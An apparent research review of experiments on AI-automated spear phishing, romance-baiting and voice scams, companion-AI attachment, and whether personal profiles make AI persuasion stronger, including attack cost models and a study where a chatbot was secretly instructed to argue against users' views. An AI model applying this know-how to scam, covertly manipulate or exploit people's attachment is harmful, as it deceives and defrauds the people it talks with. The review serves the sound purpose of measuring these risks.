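*Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates from a 2024 experiment. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. Each rate is a share of everyone in the group.

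| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control, adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Personalized by AI | 54% |
| Personalized by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Several differences help explain why 54% of people clicked in the AI emails here, compared with about 10% at the German university. The participants here had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so they were expecting messages from strangers about their interests. The university staff had been warned about phishing. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made them easier to find online. The software used stronger models and produced an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile 88% of the time. The groups were also small, so the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere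 from 35% to 71%.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), shows how much click rates depend on the setting and the message. Among its 112 participants, 19% to 28% of those who received generic control emails clicked, compared with 12% in the later experiment. For emails that people wrote using a set of rules for effective phishing, the rate was 69% to 79%.

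The human experts, who were the researchers themselves, sent a single email about a research opportunity to all 24 people in the group assigned to them. It worked as well as the emails that AI had tailored to each person, so the estimated gain from personalization in this experiment is zero. The gap between 12% and 54% mainly shows that a control message adapted from spam was less appealing than one designed for students and researchers.

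The groups are too small to establish that tailoring had no effect. The true difference between the AI emails and the shared email could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. A formatting mistake also turned a large block of text into a link in 11 copies of the shared email. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as intended. The difference could be chance, but it makes the shared email's 54% click rate an even less reliable benchmark.

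About 40% of people in the two AI groups mentioned personalization as a reason to trust the message, compared with about 20% of those who received the shared email, yet the click rates were nearly equal. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email could suit everyone only because the participants were all connected to universities, and that it would do badly in a more varied group. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

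### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues estimate that searching the web, writing profiles and composing emails for 4,010 people cost about $120, or 3 cents per person. Since 10% of the emails sent led to a click, each click cost about 30 cents. Heiding and colleagues use an average hourly wage of $34.55 for the United States and $2.25 for the world. At seven minutes of work per email, the human expert would cost about $17 per click at the US wage and $1.10 at the world wage.

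AI is cheaper per click in both cases, but an attacker targeting one particular person may still prefer the expert, whose emails are more likely to work. For a mass campaign, the more relevant comparison is with generic emails, which cost almost nothing. Among people with publicly available information, AI personalization produced about 4.6 more clicks per 100 emails than generic emails did, so each additional click cost about 65 cents.

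A click brings in money only if the victim goes on to give something away. Heiding and colleagues found no reliable figures for how often this happens, so they borrowed rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers: 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%. They also assume that each successful attack earns $136 and that building the software costs $16,120. With an AI system, the number of targets needed to recover that investment is:

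16,120 ÷ (click rate × share of clicks that pay × 136 − 0.0875)

The last figure, 8.75 cents, covers computing, sending and one minute of work per email at the global average wage. The table compares the paper's results, based on its own click rate of 54%, with the same calculation using the 10% rate from the university experiment.

| Share of clicks that pay | Targets needed at a 54% click rate | Targets needed at a 10% click rate |
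|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Never recovers the cost |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | About 69,000 |
| 7.9% | 2,832 | About 16,000 |

The attack can still make money at the lower click rate, but it needs several times as many targets, and under the most pessimistic assumption it loses money on every email.

Heiding and colleagues also conclude that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. This figure depends heavily on counting 30 minutes of human work for every recipient of the experts' email, although the experts wrote only one email. At the global average wage and the middle estimate of how many clicks make money, the estimated profit is $1.20 an hour for the experts and $98 for AI. Dividing the 30 minutes among the 24 recipients would raise the experts' figure to about $80. AI therefore has a large economic advantage over people who tailor every message by hand, but a much smaller one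 over people who write one good message for a suitable group.

### Why cheap tailoring widens the pool of targets

An attack is worth making if the expected income from a target exceeds the cost of trying. With a cost per attempt of c and a probability of success of p, the target must be worth at least c ÷ p. The click rates from the university experiment and the middle estimate that 2.35% of clicks pay give the following thresholds:

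| Who tailors the email | Cost per email | Chance of success | Minimum value of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at the US average wage | $4.03 | 0.56% | $715 |
| Expert at the global average wage | $0.26 | 0.56% | $47 |
| AI | $0.03 | 0.24% | $13 |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how tailoring emails to ordinary people can become worthwhile even if AI writes less effective emails than an expert. The change is greatest where labor is expensive and smaller for criminals who already have very cheap labor.

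Carlini and colleagues expect AI to make attacks both broad and careful. In their simple model of cyberattacks, the value of an attack is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing it. They also point out that AI's mistakes matter less to an attacker than to most users. If 10% of attempts fail because the model invents something, the attacker loses about 10% of the income and can carry on. Password guessing tolerates errors for a similar reason, though a failed email may also alert someone.

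AI could also raise the profit per victim. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose messages became public. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it flagged were correct. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its items were correct. The model also found that an executive was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Reading the whole collection cost roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, so this kind of tailoring was still fairly expensive in 2025. The experiment suggests that one successful phishing email could give an attacker much better information about the victim and their contacts than a web search would.

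### How much criminals use AI-written email

Criminals already use AI to write a large share of bulk email. Columbia Engineering describes a study in which researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks looked for AI-written text in malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They checked their detection methods against emails sent before ChatGPT existed, which almost certainly had human authors. They estimated that by April 2025, AI wrote at least 51% of the spam but only about 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The lead author said that attackers mainly used AI to correct and improve the writing, not to change their strategies. The study is not evidence that attackers personalized many of the AI-written emails.

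Official loss figures are harder to interpret. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, the FBI's report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. It counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, mostly from investment fraud. PPC Land puts AI-related losses from business email compromise at $30.3 million, about 1% of the $3 billion that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reports for all such fraud.

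The true share is probably higher than 1%, because the FBI counted a case as involving AI only when the person who complained mentioned AI. Few victims can tell whether a language model wrote an email, though some who blame AI may be mistaken. The FBI's 1% also can't be compared directly with the 14% from Barracuda's emails, because the first is a share of reported losses and the second is a share of emails that a security company intercepted.

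Phishing is also only one of several ways into an organization. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches started with software flaws, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time, and that the success of social engineering on mobile devices rose 40%. None of these sources includes a count of emails that AI tailored to one person, so it is unknown how often criminals use the method the experiments tested.

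## Scams carried on through conversation

The sender of a phishing email has one chance to guess what the recipient will find credible, but a scammer in a conversation can read each reply and adjust. Each reply shows how the person reacted to the last message and may also contain facts about them. The study of young smokers suggested that such reactions are useful for prediction. People may also confide in a friendly conversation partner, so the scammer has less need to detect what they are hiding. Detecting this was difficult in AISI's hidden-fact study.

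A conversation also lets a scammer delay the request. A request for money arouses suspicion when it comes from a stranger, but it may not when it comes from a friend of several weeks. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) analyzes real online scam conversations in which the scammer builds rapport before first mentioning money. The researchers used only conversations with at least 40 rounds of messages before that point, so their sample doesn't show how long scammers usually wait. They note that the rapport-building phase can be repetitive.

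### Inside romance-baiting scams

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months, then steers them toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they are not a random sample of the industry.

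Scams carried on through conversation have three stages: finding targets, building trust and taking the money. In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. They followed scripts and manuals, which let people without experience start quickly. Senior staff took over once a target trusted the scammer.

One trafficking survivor described having to learn each target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience during the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Scammers dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. Facts about a target also helped them decide what to say.

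Even a crude filter of this kind can be powerful. Suppose that 5% of the people who answer a first message would eventually invest, and that after a week 80% of them are still replying, compared with 20% of everyone else (all invented figures). Among those still replying, the share who would invest is:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

The scammer's odds have more than tripled without a detailed model of anyone.

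All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. None reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said the main obstacle to this was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

### A week of messages from a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the trust-building alone. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university recruit with six hours of training, and the other was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed the same general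 plan, based on scammers' manuals but limited to platonic conversation. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew. The remaining 22 reported more trust in the AI than in the human partner. If there were no real difference, a gap this large in the overall trust score would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection, and less certain for reliability. Ten of the 22 installed the AI's app, while four installed the human partner's.

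The difference in installations is less certain than the difference in trust. If all 4 people who complied with the human partner also complied with the AI, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If just one of them complied only with the human, the figure rises to 7%. The apps and pretexts also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have found one app more useful.

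The human partners were not real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than a professional. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a criminal group would probably do better. No participants received the request from a stranger, so the experiment also can't show how much the week of conversation added. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing savings.

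The experiment shows that an AI could keep up a friendly relationship for a week with people who believed it was human, and that some of them then did what it asked. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute their success to hindsight. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than coming to suspect one unprompted.

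### Voice phishing

Voice phishing, or phishing by telephone, used to require a human caller for every conversation. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built ViKing, which transcribes the other person's speech, has a language model compose a reply, and speaks the reply aloud.

The researchers recruited 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant received three calls from ViKing, one of which tried to obtain a confidential item: the chief executive's direct number, a password or a social security number. All the information was fictitious. They divided participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group stronger instructions about confidentiality than the last.

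| Instructions to participants | Gave away the item |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Be careful, because callers have deceived this company before | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 52% disclosed the item. The warnings clearly helped, but a third of the most strongly warned group still disclosed it. Of the 116 people who did not, 48 put the caller off instead of refusing, for example by suggesting an email or a transfer to a colleague.

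These rates probably don't apply to real workplaces, because participants had nothing to lose by disclosing invented data, and some may have thought that a good secretary helps callers. The experiment also had no human callers, so it doesn't show whether AI is more or less effective than a person.

Figueiredo and colleagues found that attacks were less likely to succeed in longer calls, and suggested that extra time gives people more chances to notice something wrong. However, the system was designed to hang up once an attack succeeded, which would make successful calls shorter anyway.

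Recognizing the caller as an AI did not always protect participants. After learning that the caller was an AI, 82% of them said they had realized this immediately or within a few exchanges. If their memories are accurate, at least a third of all participants recognized the AI early and still gave away the item.

A much larger later study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), had 4,100 US adults hear or read scam calls produced with leading AI voice systems or by people. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The highest rate was 36%, for calls about a relative in distress. Listeners rated some AI voices about as highly as human voices or slightly higher. The best predictor of whether listeners would comply was how persuasive they found the caller.

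The 16.5% figure is for stated intentions and includes people who were unsure, so it isn't comparable with ViKing's 52%. Listeners also couldn't reply to the recordings, so the study didn't measure what a live conversation might add.

### Four weeks with a companion-style AI

A romance scam relies on the victim's wish to keep the relationship going. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines how that wish develops. The team, from the University of Oxford and AISI, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted an open model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each participant to one.

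In the first session, people rated the companion-style versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people rated the cold versions higher than they had at first.

Participants grew more attached to the AI over time, even though they felt less and less understood by it. Each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Their sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the companion-style versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The question then referred to a permanent ending instead of a weekend break, which may explain part of the rise.

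At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. Across all five versions, 44% said goodbye, compared with about 28% of a separate group who had talked with the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool but didn't assign people at random, so the month of contact may not explain the whole difference. The goodbye rate was highest for a moderately warm version but also fairly high for the coldest one. Overall, participants did not say goodbye significantly more often to the companion-style versions than to the cold ones.

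These results suggest that whoever controls an AI may have leverage over people who would miss it, and could demand a favor or a payment for continued access. However, spending a little time on a goodbye is very different from handing over money, and people may linger partly out of politeness. Kirk and colleagues also had the AI discuss donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, which is closer to a test of this leverage, but they left those results for another paper.

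The study doesn't establish addiction either. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. They classified people by the direction of these changes, so very small changes could count. Gausen says the findings reveal "addiction-like patterns". In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a more cautious review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies don't show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

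### Three explanations for success

A scam conversation could succeed because a standard routine works on many people, because the scammer is patient and always available, or because the scammer has an accurate model of the individual. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

There is good evidence that conversational scams can rely on standard routines. The scam compounds train inexperienced workers to follow scripts, and the rapport-building in real scam conversations is repetitive, which is consistent with scripting. ViKing used three stock pretexts and obtained confidential items from over half of the participants. In Heiding and colleagues' telephone study, the recordings couldn't adapt to the listener, so modeling the listener during the call can't explain why people said they would comply. A routine also doesn't need to work on most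 people if the scammer can quickly drop those who resist.

The week-long experiment provides some evidence that patience and availability helped the AI gain trust. Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as attentive and a good listener. Both partners followed the same general plan, so the plan alone doesn't explain why people trusted the AI more. The four-week study found that attachment can grow with repeated contact even as enjoyment fades.

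Low cost makes such patience possible on a large scale. Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that a ViKing attack costs about 39 cents per call, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how strongly people had been warned. The telephone study concludes that the main danger at present is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion. At US wages, human callers would lose money, while several AI systems would make a profit. But the estimated profit is only $1 to $3 an hour, so repaying the development cost would take more than seven months of continuous calling. Criminals who use forced labor have even less to gain from switching to AI.

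There is only weak evidence that success depends on an accurate model of the individual. ViKing had only each participant's name. Participants' education, gender, age and profession had no statistically significant relation to whether they disclosed the item, although a sample of 240 could miss modest differences. In the week-long experiment, the AI kept summaries of earlier conversations, but Gressel and colleagues did not test a version without them. The AI sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted a casual apology.

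Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving the AI summaries of past conversations for half of the participants. Those participants rated the AI's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among the others. Yet memory did not make the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful, and had little effect on most other outcomes. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a companion-style version rated it 13 points more personalized than those with a cold one. Apparently, warmth alone can make people feel that an AI knows them. The summaries contained only what people had said in short daily chats, so a detailed profile from other sources could have a larger effect.

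## Whether a personal profile makes AI more persuasive

In the four-week study of companion-style AI, remembering past conversations did little to make the AI more likeable or engaging. That leaves open whether a profile helps an AI change someone's mind. Other researchers have tested this directly by having a language model argue for a position with or without facts about its audience.

Studies of personalized persuasion seem to conflict, partly because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives. The alternative may be a message written for a different kind of person, one written by a human, or a good message written for everyone. Only the last comparison measures how much tailoring adds.

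### Experiments in which tailoring helped

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had early versions of ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits, such as extraverts or people who care strongly about fairness. They ran seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. Most of the experiments tested whether people with more of a trait preferred the message written for it. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked most consistently for extraversion and openness to experience, and not at all for agreeableness.

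Most of these tests compared a matching message with one written for someone else. Only the last experiment, with 297 people, included generic advertisements. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about $230. The difference for sneakers could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT wrote the generic advertisements from a very brief request, so better ones might have reduced the advantage of tailoring.

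The experiments also relied heavily on how people rated the messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cautions that people can like a message more without changing their attitude. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of a message, tailoring raised the ratings but had no significant effect on how much people would pay or donate.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that people rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook as more persuasive when the language suited their own level of openness. Knowing about the tailoring may not protect people. Matz and colleagues told some participants in their own study that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and this made no detectable difference.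 *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted advertisements.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people changed their opinions after a debate. In the study, 900 people in the United States held ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

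The table compares the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent. The baseline is a human opponent without a profile.

| Opponent | Difference in odds | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a profile | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81% | +26% to +161% |

The 81% figure is the best-known result, but it combines the effect of the profile with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Dividing the odds for GPT-4 with a profile by the odds for GPT-4 without one isolates the profile's effect:

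1.81 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 1.49

Raising the odds by 49% would turn a 50% chance into about 60%. That is a substantial gain from six basic facts, but the evidence for it is thin. Each type of opponent took part in only 150 debates, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Estimates from small experiments with barely significant results also tend to be too high.

GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without a profile, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile affected which issues GPT-4 raised. People who received the same profile information were no more persuasive than people who didn't, although they had only a few minutes to use it.

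### Experiments with a strong generic message

Before language models could write a new message for each person, *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) studied how to choose among pretested political messages. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers randomly divided over 5,000 people into four groups. One received messages chosen by age, gender and party, one received random messages, one received the single best message, and a control group received only basic facts.

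Targeting helped much more on an immigration policy than on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. Only the targeted messages clearly moved opinion on the immigration policy, while even random messages worked on UBI. MIT News reports that targeting on one attribute, such as party, worked as well as targeting on several. These results suggest that some tailoring helps, but they are evidence against the idea that messages keep getting more persuasive as profiles get more detailed.

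In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) studied 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each participant a new message of about 200 words on one of four political issues, except for a control group that read nothing. Some messages used between one and nine correct facts about the reader, some used incorrect facts, and some used none.

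| Message | Average increase in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the reader | 4.8 |
| Fitted to someone else | 3.1 |
| Generic | 6.2 |

The generic messages had the largest average effect, but their lead over the correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. Each additional fact about the reader added only about 0.1 points, which could also be due to chance.

The results for one issue, support for NATO, show why the choice of comparison matters. The generic message raised support by 8.4 points, messages fitted to the reader by 5.6, and messages fitted to someone else by 1.0. Without the generic message, the experiment would have suggested that tailoring works very well. GPT-4 had instructions to use the facts about the reader, even where they made the argument worse.

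In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), the researchers stress that they tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and they don't conclude that tailoring fails in general. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one. In its two experiments, most types of AI message shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

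The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far each conversation moved opinions. They gave the models personal information in three ways. Some models received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Others were trained on past conversations that included this information and facts such as age and party. In the third, software used all of this information to choose among possible replies.

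On average, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method of using it added more than 1 point. The gain is almost certainly real, but it is about a twentieth of the average effect of 9.4 points and smaller than the gains from other changes.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
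| Ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

The software that picked replies had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. Like a password model, it applies patterns learned from many people to someone new. With open models, these patterns helped several times as much as personal information did. With leading commercial models, the software added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because the replies it chose from were too similar.

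These results conflict with the live debate experiment less than they seem to. The experiment probably overestimated the gain because it included so few debates. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it does in a long conversation.

### AI against expert persuaders

Researchers have also disagreed about whether AI persuades better than people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Results varied widely between comparisons, and chance would explain only about a quarter of that variation.

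Together, the model, the topic and the choice between a conversation and a single message accounted for 82% of the real differences between results. None had a clear effect alone. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a calculation with so many factors and only 12 results can fit accidental patterns. The calculation also implies that the GPT-3 family is more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which seems unlikely. Only the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues used personal profiles, so the meta-analysis can't show whether profiles help. The researchers finished their search in May 2025, before many stronger models were released.

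In a much larger contest since then, AI clearly outperformed expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, leading AI models and several groups of human persuaders tried to change people's views on political issues in the UK. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

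AI changed opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary online workers did. It beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, the debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity after the conversation. Those who talked with AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity.

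The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at roughly human speed and length, and the true difference under those limits is probably less than 2 points either way. Without the limits, it answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far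 opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

This suggests that the AI's lead comes mainly from the quantity of information it gives, not from a detailed model of the listener. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the limits also gave people more time to think between replies and left the AI less space to answer their objections. When the AI had to be brief, people's ratings of how well it understood them fell, but their ratings of its arguments fell by nearly twice as much.

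An AI that makes many arguments may have less need for a profile. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments on an issue and each person finds exactly one of them convincing (invented figures). An AI that knows nothing about the person has a 30% chance of including the right one if it makes 12 arguments. If it makes 37, the chance is 92.5%, and a profile can add little. Similarly, personal facts are most useful to a password guesser who has only a few tries. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the greater chance of including a convincing argument as one of several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, but we can't tell from their data which reasons apply.

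### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with features similar to commercial ones and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. Participants who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences from it.

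After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view on UBI whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
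|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly UBI | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of 0 to about 0.07 standard deviations.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up UBI, even though the researchers chose an issue related to jobs and money and later added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. It raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned.

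Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The average effect on a group is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on those people. The secret instructions led the chatbot to argue its assigned side at least once with an additional 51% of participants, and the estimated effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

If the chatbot had moved those people as far as the overt conversation did, the average would have been about 0.18. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weaker effect on the people it did reach reduced it by a further factor of about five. The covert arguments were also shorter, with sentences that mentioned UBI typically totaling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. This fits the other evidence that the amount of information matters.

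People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it in the future. They didn't use it noticeably less during the experiment.

### Whether laboratory effects carry into daily life

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to discuss politics. They cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when only about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. People who do raise politics are also likely to be politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change. When Hackenburg and colleagues reported their 2025 experiments, they also questioned whether people would hold long political conversations without being paid.

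Laboratory effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the contest with experts. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the conversation.

This fading makes the comparison between covert and overt persuasion somewhat unfair, because Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. In a separate test on the same platform, they had the chatbot present social media favorably, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If the overt effect on UBI faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 standard deviations after three weeks, still more than six times the covert effect.

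The field experiment may well also understate what a determined company or campaign could do. The chatbot had instructions to be subtle and to raise UBI at most once in a relevant session. The researchers didn't train the model to be more persuasive, although such training has worked in other experiments. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Even a very small effect could matter in a close election if it reached millions of people.

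The shortage of openings to persuade mainly limits an assistant that waits for its user to raise a subject. Scammers and campaigns that text voters start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages per election cycle. Many recipients will ignore them, and neither experiment measured how many people would reply to an unexpected message and stay for a long discussion.

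The two sides therefore disagree more about how often people will have these conversations than about how persuasive the conversations can be. The laboratory results are good evidence that AI can change the opinions of people who engage with it, while the field experiment is good evidence that discreetly changing a chatbot's instructions has little effect on a political view over two months. The researchers didn't compare chatbots with and without personal information, so the field experiment doesn't show how much that information helped.

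### Why profiles add so little

**The same arguments may work on most people.** If so, even an accurate profile would add little. In the contest with experts, the AI had a clear lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, including groups defined by age and politics. Its approach therefore worked broadly, but individual arguments may still have worked better on some people than on others. The immigration result from Tappin and colleagues suggests that the best message depends on the audience for some issues.

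A phishing email that mentions a real coworker may be more convincing because the detail makes the sender seem genuine. In an open policy debate, facts about the listener don't provide the same kind of evidence.

**The profiles may contain too little useful information.** *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most persuasion experiments tell models to tailor their arguments to someone's opinion or to characteristics such as age and education. Such facts revealed little about individuals in the tests of digital twins, and in PUPPET, even personality and values barely helped models predict belief shifts. Hackenburg and Margetts also found no benefit from adding more facts of the same kind. The young smokers' earlier reactions to similar messages were much more useful for prediction, but none of the persuasion experiments described here gave the AI a comparable record of people's past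 reactions.

Some richer profiles have also had limited effects. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. For one group, the AI used answers from a survey that typically took 26 minutes, and for another it used summaries of earlier sessions. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it changed mainly because of repeated contact, not personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The researchers didn't test whether personalization helped an AI argue for a position, so better profiles might still help with that.

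**The AI may already adapt to the listener during a conversation.** Someone who says, "I can't support this because it costs too much," tells the AI something more useful than their age or party. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Part of that advantage could come from answering people's objections, but a conversation also contains more information. Adaptation can't fully explain why tailoring to a profile fails to help, because tailoring also failed in the single messages tested by Hackenburg and Margetts, where the AI received no replies.

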